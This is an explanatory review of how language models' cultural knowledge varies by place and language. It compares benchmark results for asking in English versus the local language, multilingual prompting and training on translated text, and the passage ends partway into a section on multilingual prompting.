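# Translated Prompts and Translated Training Data as Remedies for Uneven Cultural Knowledge in Language Models

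## Uneven cultural knowledge and the two translation remedies

A large language model is a program that learns from a mass of text how passages continue, and it can use this skill to answer questions in dozens of languages. What it can answer depends heavily on what people have put online, which covers some places better than others. Models therefore have more cultural knowledge of some places than of others, meaning knowledge of what people there commonly know about daily life, customs, history, institutions and arts. Answers also depend on the language of the question, and the same model may be right in English and wrong in Amharic. Researchers have tried two remedies that rely on translation. One is to ask the question in another language, or in several, without changing the model. The other is to train the model on translated or multilingual text.

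When people were asked on which holiday the whole family comes together, four of five Americans answered Thanksgiving, and all five Britons answered Christmas. All five respondents from Azerbaijan named Novruz, the spring new year, and all five from Assam, in north-eastern India, named Bihu. South Koreans named Chuseok, an autumn festival, and the Lunar New Year. Ethiopians split between Easter, Ramadan and the New Year. Locals can answer such a question without thinking, but a model has to learn the answer from its training text, and people seldom write down what everyone around them knows.

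### The BLEnD benchmark

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected these answers for *BLEnD*, a benchmark, or fixed set of questions for comparing models. It covers 16 countries and regions. At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that fit only one country, which left 500 templates. They inserted the name of each place, and native speakers translated the results, which gave 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages. These range from high-resource languages such as English, Spanish and Chinese, which have a lot of digital text available for training, to low-resource languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Assamese, which have little.

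Five people answered each question. They had to have spent more than half their lives in the place concerned, a rule the researchers relaxed for North Korea, and each could give up to three answers. Local reviewers then threw out replies that missed the point and merged different wordings of the same thing. A model's score for a place *c* is the percentage of questions on which its reply contains at least one of the answers people gave:

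S(c) = (100 / |Q|) × Σ s(q, c)

The sum runs over every question q in the set Q, and s(q, c) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Myung and colleagues averaged this score over two prompts, a plain one and one with an instruction to act as a person from the place.

The rule is generous, since a model that replied "Christmas" for every place would score on the family question in at least eight of the sixteen places, including Indonesia and Northern Nigeria, where some respondents named it. The rule also favours places with long lists of accepted answers, which average 4.38 answers per question for the US and 2.55 for Ethiopia. But list length cannot explain most of the differences between places, because Assam has the longest lists and still scores low.

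The 2024 results are dated, but later work still starts from them. Across the tested models, the average score was 79.22 for the US in English, 50.78 for Iran in Persian, 21.18 for Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12.18 for Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 83.19 for the US and 25.85 for Ethiopia. This 57.34-point difference is an example of the gap between cultures, which is the difference in a model's score on comparable questions about different cultures. Part of it came from the language of the question, since GPT-4's score for Ethiopia rose to 45.97 when the researchers asked in English instead of Amharic. Even with every question in English, GPT-4's scores ranged from 83.19 for the US to 37.69 for Northern Nigeria, a gap of 45.5 points.

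### The gap in 2026

The closest thing to a repeat is *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of a language and a place and opened it as a contest for research teams. It concentrated on the newly added places because developers may have trained models on the original questions, public since 2024. GPT-4.1, the baseline, scored 85.2 for Singapore in English, 43.4 for Morocco in English and 31.2 for Morocco in Arabic. The top-ranked team only matched GPT-4.1's average of 59.5 and scored 32 for Morocco in Arabic. Because the places differ from those of 2024, the 54-point gap between Singapore in English and Morocco in Arabic is not evidence of a slight improvement on the 57-point gap of 2024, but it does suggest a gap of similar size.

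*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 more recent models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, and each has a single checkable answer. The score combines the share of right answers among all questions with the share among those the model attempted. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. Scores for the same model vary widely by language. Gemini-3.1-Pro ranged from 79.7 in French to 52.8 in Japanese, and Claude-Opus-4.7 from 68.9 in French to 11.3 in Chinese. Claude-Opus-4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8% of all questions, so caution may explain some of its drop in Chinese.

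MSQA is better suited to comparing models within one language than to measuring the gap between cultures. Its question sets vary in difficulty by language. The Thai and Portuguese questions tend to be easy, while the Japanese ones tend to be difficult questions about history and belief. MSQA also has no questions in Hausa, Amharic or any other language native to Africa, where BLEnD's scores were lowest.

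*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use their knowledge of a custom, which is a different skill from having it. Each of its 2,610 items, from 51 regions and in 14 languages, describes a practical situation and asks a question whose answer depends on a local rule or habit. The best result was 44.48%, from Gemini-2.5-Pro with web search, though the models date from mid-2025 and stronger ones have come out since. Low scores are partly by design. Lin and colleagues dropped every item that all 15 tested configurations got right and had annotators make easy items harder, and Chen and colleagues also flagged for review the questions that their pilot models answered too reliably. A score of 44 or 69 is therefore not an estimate of how much ordinary local knowledge a model has.

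### Language, country and culture

All these benchmarks sort questions by language, country or both, but neither languages nor countries correspond exactly to cultures. North and South Korea share a language, yet GPT-4 scored 80.95 for the South and 49.32 for the North in BLEnD. Ousidhoum and colleagues found similar gaps for GPT-4.1 in Arabic, with 64.6 for Egypt and 31.2 for Morocco, and in Tamil, with 65.2 for Singapore and 38.6 for Sri Lanka. One country can also have several languages and communities. For Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored between 65.2 and 85.2, depending on whether the questions and answers were in Tamil, Malay, Mandarin or English.

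A country average also hides differences in religion, age, income, gender and education. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own grouping by region. BLEnD's Ethiopian answers come from five people, all men with university degrees. The term "local language", for the main language of the culture a question is about, is therefore a simplification. Asking in Arabic does not by itself point a model to Morocco, so the prompt usually also needs a cultural cue, meaning words that name or suggest a culture, such as a country or a birthplace.

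### How training text is spread over languages

The scores roughly follow the supply of text. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), Daniel Gerszon Mahler reported that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and little presence online. The collections that developers train on are similarly uneven. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), is 55% English, and nearly 200 languages share the rest. French has 584 billion tokens and Basque has 3.2 billion, about one for every 5,000 in English. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of non-English web text, has some 60 billion words of Indonesian, the language of the world's fourth most populous country, compared with 589 billion of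 Russian.

The content of the training data is a problem as well as its volume. For up to 25 of the smaller languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from translated scripture, but little about local daily life, such as what people buy from street stalls.

Commercial developers rarely publish the share of each language in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated these shares by having models generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages. English makes up 43% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but an estimated 92% of the training text of Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Most of the rest of Qwen 3's training text is Chinese, leaving under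 4% for all other languages combined. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose proportions Meta had disclosed, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, which supports the order of the languages better than the exact percentages.

They also compared models trained on different amounts of Japanese text. Scores on mathematics and general questions in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, regardless of language, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation spent specifically on Japanese text. The regression explains only 57% of the variation, and the evidence covers one language. Still, the result is directly relevant to the remedies because reasoning skill seems to carry over from English far more readily than knowledge of local life.

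### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model can get the family holiday wrong for different reasons, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another.

**Missing knowledge** means that the fact was absent from the training text or too rare there for the model to learn. Repeated sampling gives a rough test. Chen and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each MSQA question and looked at the best and the worst. On some questions the right answer appeared occasionally, which points to partial knowledge or a lucky guess. Where knowledge was weak or absent, even the best answer was poor. English sources would not have supplied much of this knowledge either, since an audit of the 913 questions in other languages found direct evidence in English for only 43.

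In **failed recall**, the model has learned a fact, perhaps from English text, but does not produce it when the question is in Amharic. GPT-4 gained 20 points on Ethiopia when the questions were in English, so it must have already learned the facts behind that gain. But on Northern Nigeria, GPT-4 did better in Hausa (45.93) than in English (37.69). Which language gives better access to a culture varies with the model and the place.

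**Weak command of the language** can make a model misread the question or write the answer badly. Myung and colleagues had people sort GPT-4's wrong answers by type, and found Turkish replies to Azerbaijani questions and North Korean answers in words that only South Koreans use. Scoring by matching words adds to the errors, since it marks a correct dish wrong if the spelling is odd. Culture-agnostic questions, which need knowledge of no particular culture, help to isolate this cause. Takase and Honda gave Qwen3-32B the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and it solved 95.6% in English but 74.4% in Swahili, a drop that ignorance of local customs cannot explain.

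In practice, the causes occur together. Comparing Amharic with English cannot show whether the model failed to recall a fact or has a weak command of Amharic, because translation into English removes both problems. A control run on MSQA gives some idea of how much each cause contributes on hard questions. Direct answers scored 21.1 in the original language and 25.5 after translation into English. The model got roughly three quarters of the questions wrong in either language, and missing knowledge is the most likely reason for most of these errors.

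Translating the prompt can help when a model fails to recall a fact or has a weak command of the language, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Training on translated text can help with all three problems. More text in Amharic should improve a model's Amharic, and seeing the same fact in two languages may make it easier to recall in both. Translated text can also supply missing knowledge, but only if the source text contains it. For example, an English article about Ethiopian holidays, translated into Amharic, might teach a model about Fasika, the Ethiopian Easter, but a translated article about Thanksgiving would not.

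### The two remedies step by step

The prompt remedy works on one question at a time. Suppose someone asks in Amharic when Ethiopian families come together.

1. A translation system, or the model itself, puts the question into English and keeps the cultural cue "in Ethiopia".
2. The model answers in English: "Easter".
3. The system translates the answer back, ideally as "Fasika". A clumsy rendering at this step can spoil a correct answer.
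4. If the system has asked in several languages, it combines the answers, for example by taking the most frequent one or by having the model merge them into a single reply.

Researchers call the version that uses several languages "multilingual prompting." The remedy needs no access to the model's internals and works with any commercial system, but it requires extra computation for every question.

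The training remedy happens once, before anyone asks anything.

1. Developers choose the source text. This choice fixes which facts can get into the model at all.
2. They translate it, nearly always by machine. Oepen and colleagues, for instance, translated high-quality English documents to make extra training text for under-represented languages.
3. They filter the result to remove garbled, repetitive or wrongly labelled text.
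4. They train the model on what remains.

The last step can be pretraining (the first training on a large amount of text), continued pretraining (more training of the same kind on new text), or fine-tuning (later training on selected examples, such as questions with good answers).

Filtering is difficult even for native text, meaning text originally written in the language concerned. Oepen and colleagues ran automatic language identification, removed near-duplicates and scored each document for quality. Human readers then checked samples and judged that between 66% and 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. Two readers of the Czech sample were asked to mark unnatural text, such as obvious machine translation. One flagged 34% of it and the other 1%. If native speakers disagree that much about what sounds natural, there is no firm standard for automatically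 filtering out bad translations.

### Two measures of success

A remedy can succeed by raising a model's average score over all cultures or by reducing the difference between the best-served and worst-served cultures. The invented scores below show how a remedy can succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

| | Culture A | Culture B | Culture C | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 60 | 25 | 55 | 55 |
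| Remedy 1 | 90 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 55 |
| Remedy 2 | 80 | 62 | 41 | 61 | 39 |

Remedy 1 gives the higher average and everyone gains from it, but people from culture C are as far behind as before. Remedy 2 adds less overall and puts nearly all of it where scores were lowest. A smaller gap is not good in itself, so it has to be read alongside the separate scores. If culture A's score fell from 80 to 65 and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to 40 and no one would be better off.

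Published results often give only the average. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 78.45 for GPT-5-chat over BLEnD's sixteen cultures, which does not show how much scores vary between cultures. The average can also overstate a model's knowledge. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 78.06 on the same questions, but only 57.25 on a version with reworded questions and more plausible wrong options.

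## Asking in English or in the local language

Direct comparisons of English and the local language have produced opposite results. On everyday questions about Indonesia, eight models scored 15.7 points higher on average in Indonesian than in English. On questions about the monuments, national parks, wars and leaders of nine countries, models usually did better in English than in the country's own language. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models and between languages, and some from where the questions originated. A score also reflects both how well a model handles a language and how easily it recalls a particular fact in that language.

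### Where English does better

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of prompting on six standard benchmarks covering 24 languages other than English. The tasks included school mathematics, cause and effect, short factual questions and news summaries. The main models were ChatGPT (a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 2 70B. In one condition, the model received everything in the local language, along with a request to think step by step. In another, Google Translate translated the question into English and the model reasoned in English. For tasks with a written answer, the system translated the answer back.

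Translation raised ChatGPT's average from 53.8 to 61.4 for high-resource languages and from 41.8 to 59.0 for low-resource ones. Llama 2's average for low-resource languages rose from 28.8 to 54.4. ChatGPT solved 10% of the mathematics problems in Telugu, a language of southern India, and 67.2% after they were translated.

The size of the gain depended on the translator. With NLLB, an open translation model, ChatGPT's low-resource average was 54.2 instead of 59.0. ChatGPT could also translate the mathematics problems itself with little loss of accuracy, solving 70.2% of them from its own translations and 73.9% from Google's. When Llama 2 translated the problems itself, its score fell from 53.3% to 34.6%. Its score in Telugu was only 4.8%, presumably because a model that is weak at understanding Telugu is also weak at translating it.

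These tasks are mostly culture-agnostic, and most of the questions were translated from English. Translating them back roughly restores the originals, so they are close to the best case for translating prompts into English. A question that a Telugu speaker wrote in Telugu lacks this advantage because it has no English original.

In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the US and the UK with a benchmark called XNationQA. They took 1,760 items from English Wikipedia lists of these countries' leaders, wars, national parks and UNESCO sites. They worded each question four ways in English and used Google Translate and GPT-4 to translate them into six more languages, giving 49,280 multiple-choice questions. A typical question asks which part of China the Wuyi Mountains National Park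 is in, with other Chinese regions as the wrong options.

When asked in English, GPT-4, the best of the eight main models, correctly located 97.3% of the national parks, compared with 83.1% in Hindi and 60.0% in Chinese. For monuments the figures were 96.1%, 87.9% and 80.8%. A country's own language was often not the best one for questions about that country. Yet the models had no less knowledge about Asia than about other regions. Averaged over all seven languages, GPT-4 dated 93.5% of China's wars correctly, compared with 59.3% of Spain's and 31.1% of Russia's. Much of the models' knowledge about China was therefore easier to retrieve in English than in Chinese.

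Tanwar and colleagues also measured consistency by dividing the number of facts a model got right in all seven languages by the number it got right in at least one. GPT-4 scored 62.6% for monuments. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 2.2%, but 72.4% when the measure covered only English, German, Spanish and Russian.

Missing knowledge cannot explain some of the lowest scores. Each question has four options, so random guessing would earn about 25%, but Mixtral answered only 9.3% of the questions about leaders correctly in Hindi. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.0% on monuments in English and 78.5% in Spanish, which also looks more like a problem with the answer format than a lack of knowledge.

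The choice of facts also favours English. Everything in XNationQA has an entry in English Wikipedia, so the dataset excludes any local custom that nobody has described in English. It also includes facts, such as the birth year of a head of state, that are quite unlike everyday cultural knowledge.

### Where the local language does better

The Indonesian result comes from Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*. They took 500 everyday questions from BLEnD for each of seven places and varied the language and the culture separately, so that, for instance, they asked about both China and the US in Chinese and in English. Averaged over eight models, questions about China scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. Questions about Iran scored almost the same in both languages, 0.95 points lower in Persian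 than in English, partly because some of the models had seen little or no Persian in training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the pattern in miniature:

| | Questions about the US | Questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching to Chinese lowered scores by one point on American questions and raised them by six on Chinese ones. General skill in Chinese cannot explain a gain that appears on only one set of questions. Smaller models in the same study did worse outside English on tasks without local content. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered 64.4% of a set of exam questions correctly in English and 52.4% in Indonesian.

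Asking in the local language did not remove the gap between cultures. When asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models still scored higher on the US than on Spain. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 74.5 on the US and 58.9 on Spain.

The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of asking in the local language. An English reply has to match a translation of the local answers, and names of dishes and festivals often have several English spellings, so a correct reply may be marked wrong.

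Ying and colleagues also recorded the most active units (neurons) in each layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models wrote their answers. They then calculated what share of these neurons were active for the local-language version of a question but not for the English one. In languages where asking locally helped, this share was generally higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the US. In languages where it did not help, such as Sundanese (spoken in West Java), the share was lower. Spanish was an exception. The pattern fits the idea that models can access some knowledge more easily in the local language than in English, but it is a correlation in two small models.

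*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that almost all models answered Chinese and Korean questions better in the original than in English translation. Llama 3 models did better with the Chinese and Korean versions even though they mostly replied to them in English. The language of the question can apparently affect recall even when the model writes its answer in English.

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) report the most striking results in favor of the local language. They paired each of 13 languages with one country and asked 14 models about 800 questions per language about which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician belongs to. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the country's own language and 9.9% of the time in the others. Llama-3-8B was wrong 4.6% and 25.8% of the time.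 Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not in English or Swahili.

However, the right answer to every own-language question is the country paired with that language, so a model that answered "Nepal" to everything in Nepali would make no errors on the Nepali questions about Nepal, even if it knew nothing about the country. The comparison is also with the average of the twelve other languages, which include Swahili and Thai, rather than with English, where most models had error rates below 15%.

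Aggarwal and colleagues turned the two error rates, written as fractions, into a transfer score:

transfer = 2 × (1 / (|own-language error − other-language error| + 1) − 1/2)

Llama-3-70B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.65, where 1 means equal error rates. A model that is always wrong would also score 1, so this score was combined with a separate one for accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' results also change when the questions come from real users. They took up to 100 requests in each of ten languages from a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-4o rate the replies. ChatGPT did better with the original requests than with English translations in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and had mixed results in low-resource languages. Llama 2 did better with the translations in all ten languages.

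On real school exams in language and social science, translation again helped Llama 2 in every language and had mixed effects on ChatGPT. It hurt two Chinese-built models, Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, on the Chinese exams, although it helped Yi in some other languages. The advice to use the native language for culture-related tasks is therefore based largely on results for Chinese questions, from models that were strong in Chinese.

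| Study | Origin of the questions | Language with better results |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, standard tasks | Mostly English tests, translated | English |
| Liu and colleagues, school exams | Local exams | English for Llama 2, Chinese for Chinese-built models on Chinese exams, mixed for ChatGPT |
| Tanwar and colleagues | English Wikipedia, translated | Usually English |
| Ying and colleagues | People in each place | Chinese and Indonesian, with Persian about level with English |
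| Aggarwal and colleagues | Templates, machine-translated | The country's own, compared with the average of the others |

Models tend to answer better in English when the questions were originally written in English. But English also did better on the locally written MSQA questions and in GPT-4's answers about Ethiopia. A model can recall a fact more easily in Amharic and still answer worse because its Amharic is poor.

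### Separating language skill from access to knowledge

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure the two effects separately, using a larger version of the comparison in the Claude table. They tested 79 models in Chinese, Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Korean, French, Japanese, Bengali, Dutch, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu.

Each language had two sets of questions. The culture-agnostic set had 2,058 items from Global-MMLU, a translated exam-style test. The culture-specific items, 6,093 in all, came from regional exams and other local sources, and native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these items into English. Both the English and local-language prompts for the culture-specific questions named the country, so the cultural cue stayed the same.

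Percentages from the two sets are hard to compare, because one set may simply be more difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is a model's ability on one set of questions in one language, and b is the difficulty of the question. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The formula can also be written as

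ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The researchers assumed that a question's difficulty b is the same in every language, so b cancels when the same question is compared in two languages, and the difference in log-odds equals the difference in θ. They estimated all abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded answers. Since only differences between θ and b matter, they fixed the average difficulty at zero.

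They then calculated three gaps for each model and language:

- GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap is meant to capture general skill in the language. LocalGap shows which language gives better results on local questions, whatever the reason. KnowledgeGap is LocalGap corrected for general skill, and a positive value suggests that local knowledge is easier to reach in the local language.

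GlobalGap was negative for every model and language in the main results, with a mean of −0.79. At that mean, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time in English would do so 31% of the time in the local language. Models did worse than in English even in French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44). LocalGap was +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but near zero or negative for most other languages. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases.

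The researchers also grouped the languages by how much digital text they have, from level 1 (least) to level 4. The last column converts LocalGap into the chance that the model correctly answers a culture-specific question in the local language if it gets that question right half the time in English.

| Level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | Chance in local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
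| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 | 43% |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 | 44% |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 | 48% |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 | 55% |

Telugu and Nepali have both the largest language penalty and the largest KnowledgeGap. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in these languages is about 23% for a culture-agnostic question and 43% for a culture-specific one. Without the language penalty, the KnowledgeGap of +0.95 would raise the chance on the culture-specific question to about 72%. This is the "masked advantage" of the title. A model may seem to know little about Nepal when asked in Nepali because it is weak in the language.

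GlobalGap shrinks steadily as the amount of text increases, with a correlation of 0.84 between resource level and the gap. KnowledgeGap shows no such trend (−0.30). This suggests that more text mainly improves a model's command of the language, and that asking about a place in its own language helps at every resource level.

### Which models do better in the local language

The four commercial models in the study (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had some of the smallest language penalties. LocalGap was positive for most of their language pairings, meaning that the local language usually did better without any correction. In most open model families, LocalGap rose with model size. KnowledgeGap rose less regularly and peaked at a middle size in some families.

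A model's origin also matters. In Chinese, the mean LocalGap was +1.07 for Chinese-built models and +0.28 for the rest. In Arabic, two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +0.82 and the others −0.12, so a developer testing only American models would have concluded that Arabic questions should be translated into English. The difference was smaller in French, with +0.70 for locally built models and +0.38 for the rest. KnowledgeGap was also higher for locally built models in all three languages, which suggests that their training added some local knowledge as well as language skill.

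Five other models are general-purpose models that developers trained further for a single language. The changes in the table are relative to the average general-purpose model on the same language.

| Model | Language | LocalGap | Change | KnowledgeGap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Krikri 8B | Greek | +0.39 | +0.65 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
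| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | +0.75 | +0.64 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | +0.31 | +0.36 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

All five did better on local questions in the local language than in English. Their GlobalGap also moved towards zero, from about −0.77 to −0.42 on average, but stayed negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra training added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly language skill in Persian and Arabic.

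Five models are a small sample for drawing such a distinction, and they differ in size, starting point and training data. The gap can also narrow because English performance falls. If extra training in Greek makes a model worse in English, its LocalGap rises even though its Greek answers are no better. One would need the Greek scores from before and after training to know whether Greek users gained anything.

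### How far to trust the correction

KnowledgeGap measures access to knowledge only if the penalty for weak language skill is the same on culture-agnostic and culture-specific questions and translation causes no losses. To see the effect of dropping these assumptions, let k be the true advantage of the local language in reaching local knowledge. Let p_a and p_s be the penalties for weak language skill on culture-agnostic and culture-specific questions, and let t_a and t_s be the losses from translation on each set.

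The culture-agnostic questions began in English, so translation loss lowers the local-language score. The culture-specific ones began in the local language, so translation loss lowers the English score. This gives

GlobalGap = −p_a − t_a

LocalGap = k − p_s + t_s

KnowledgeGap = k + (p_a − p_s) + t_a + t_s

Both translation losses push KnowledgeGap up. Even if k were zero, imperfect translation alone would produce what looks like a local advantage.

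**Unequal penalties.** Culture-agnostic exam questions often contain technical terms or need several steps of reasoning, so weak language skill may lower scores on them more than on questions about a festival. Much academic material is also easier to find in English, so English may have an access advantage on these questions, which GlobalGap would count as language skill. In both cases p_a is larger than p_s and KnowledgeGap is too high. KnowledgeGap could also be too low, since questions about local law or literature can contain rare words that a model understands poorly.

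The study's version of the Rasch model does not account for lucky guesses, which matter when questions have four options. Suppose a language model can answer 40% of an easy set in English and 20% in the local language without guessing, and guesses the rest. It will score 55% and 40%, a gap of −0.61 in log-odds. If the shares for a harder set are 20% and 10%, it will score 40% and 32.5%, a gap of −0.33. Switching to the local language halves the share it can answer without guessing in both sets, but subtracting the gaps gives a KnowledgeGap of +0.28. If the culture-specific questions are the harder ones, some of the measured advantage could come from guessing.

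**Translation loss.** Zhang and colleagues paid native speakers to rate the English versions of the culture-specific questions. The share of poor translations ranged from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali, and the researchers removed these and any rated only acceptable. Even if the poor translations had been kept, they would have been too few to produce the result. If a model had to guess on 7% of the questions, a score of 50% would fall to about 48%, a change of 0.07 in log-odds, compared with a KnowledgeGap of 0.95.

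Smaller losses are harder to rule out. A rater can confirm that an English sentence has the right meaning, but not that it uses the words in which the model learned the fact. A translated proverb or poem title may keep its meaning but be hard to recognise. The native speakers also checked only the culture-specific questions, and the researchers relied on existing Global-MMLU translations for the culture-agnostic ones. Machine translation into Telugu and Nepali is generally weaker than into French, so t_a could be largest where KnowledgeGap is largest.

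The design would be stronger if Telugu speakers also wrote new culture-agnostic questions in Telugu, which would reverse the direction of translation for that set. Researchers could also translate the local questions into English and back into Telugu, and use any drop in scores as a rough measure of translation's effect.

LocalGap is the safer measure because it compares the same questions in two languages and does not correct for skill. Unequal penalties and guessing cannot make it positive, although losses in translating the questions into English could. The positive values for Chinese, French and most pairings of the commercial models are therefore better evidence for asking in the local language than the 98% figure. The 72% estimate for Telugu and Nepali depends on all the assumptions and is probably too high. The number of culture-specific questions also varies, from 1,000 in Chinese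 to 129 in Telugu, 75 in Polish and 73 in Japanese.

All the questions were multiple-choice, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. For the open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so a model could answer correctly without writing any Nepali. In ordinary use, a model has to write the answer itself, so weak language skills would probably do more harm.

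### Translating only part of the prompt

A prompt usually contains instructions as well as a question, and the two can be in different languages. Liu and colleagues left the questions in the local language and changed only the instructions to English. ChatGPT's average rose from 50.8 to 56.4 for high-resource languages and from 40.8 to 46.0 for low-resource ones. Also asking it to reason step by step in English raised the averages to 59.6 and 49.6. For low-resource languages, this was still well below the 59.0 it reached with full translation. But for Qwen1.5-72B on Chinese tasks, a Chinese question with English reasoning gave the best average, 65.7 compared with 64.2 for full translation.

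Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *How and Where to Translate?*, split the prompt into smaller parts. They asked five open models to read customers' remarks in Hindi or French, 6,000 in each language, and pick each customer's intention from a list. They left the remarks in the original language and translated the description of the model's role, the rules and the list of options, separately and in combination.

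No single arrangement suited every model. Compared with an all-English frame, putting the role and rules into Hindi raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.7%, while putting the options into Hindi lowered it by 12.8%. With everything in Hindi, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell by a third. With everything in French, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by almost as much, but the accuracy of BLOOMZ, a model trained for many languages, rose by 13.4%. All five models did worse when they had to choose from Hindi options and copy one out.

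The task requires no cultural knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests a useful compromise for local questions, especially with models that read a language better than they write it. The question can stay in its original language, with its names and idioms intact, while the instructions and reasoning are in English. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which translating only the worked examples in a prompt gave the best results for low-resource languages and made little difference for high-resource ones.

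### Choosing a language

For questions about local life, the local language is a sensible default when the model is strong and recent or was built in the region, or when the language has plenty of text, as French and Chinese do. For a small general-purpose model and a language like Nepali, English is still the better choice on average. The expected difference on local questions is modest, about 50% to 43%, and much smaller than the gains on translated mathematics would suggest. For calculations and general knowledge, English remains the safer choice with most models.

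Asking in English also means translating the reply for a Nepali speaker, a step that multiple-choice tests leave out. A weak model should not do the translating itself. If asking in English improves the answers only slightly, a poor translation of the reply could cancel the gain.

Asking in the local language will probably become the better choice in more places as models improve. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the newest models, and their successors may have smaller language penalties. But the Arabic results show that an average over models is a poor guide to any particular one. A developer can check a model by collecting a few hundred questions that local people have written in their own language, then asking the model each question in both that language and English. Having local people mark written answers would avoid most of the problems with spelling and guessing.

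How the choice of language affects the gap between cultures depends on which language people use now. If they ask everything in English, switching to the local language everywhere would help with questions about France and China and hurt with questions about Nepal, so the gap would probably widen. Choosing the better language for each place would raise the average, but most of the gain would still go to cultures that models already know fairly well. But most people presumably ask in their own language. If so, choosing the better language would change little for French speakers and help Nepali speakers, so the gap would narrow.

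## Asking in several languages and combining the answers

Multilingual prompting asks the same question in several languages, so nobody has to choose one before seeing an answer. It relies on models recalling different facts in different languages. In *X-FACTR* (2020), an early test of multilingual models, almost half of the facts came up in only one language. Asking in five languages gives a model more chances to produce such a fact, but up to four of the five answers may then be wrong, so the result depends on how the system combines them.

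### One version per language

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, added a matching cultural cue to each language's version of the question. The basic cue is a sentence such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", written in Chinese. A richer set adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. The Chinese version, for example, describes someone born in Beijing who likes Peking duck. They sent each version to the model separately and translated the replies back into English before combining them.

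Each language version of the question needs a separate call to the model. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, also had models work through several languages within a single reply. In 99% of cases the answer stayed the same after the first change of language, presumably because the model's earlier text was still in its context.

### More varied answers

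Wang and colleagues aimed for more varied answers rather than more accurate ones. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in English, Chinese and Japanese.

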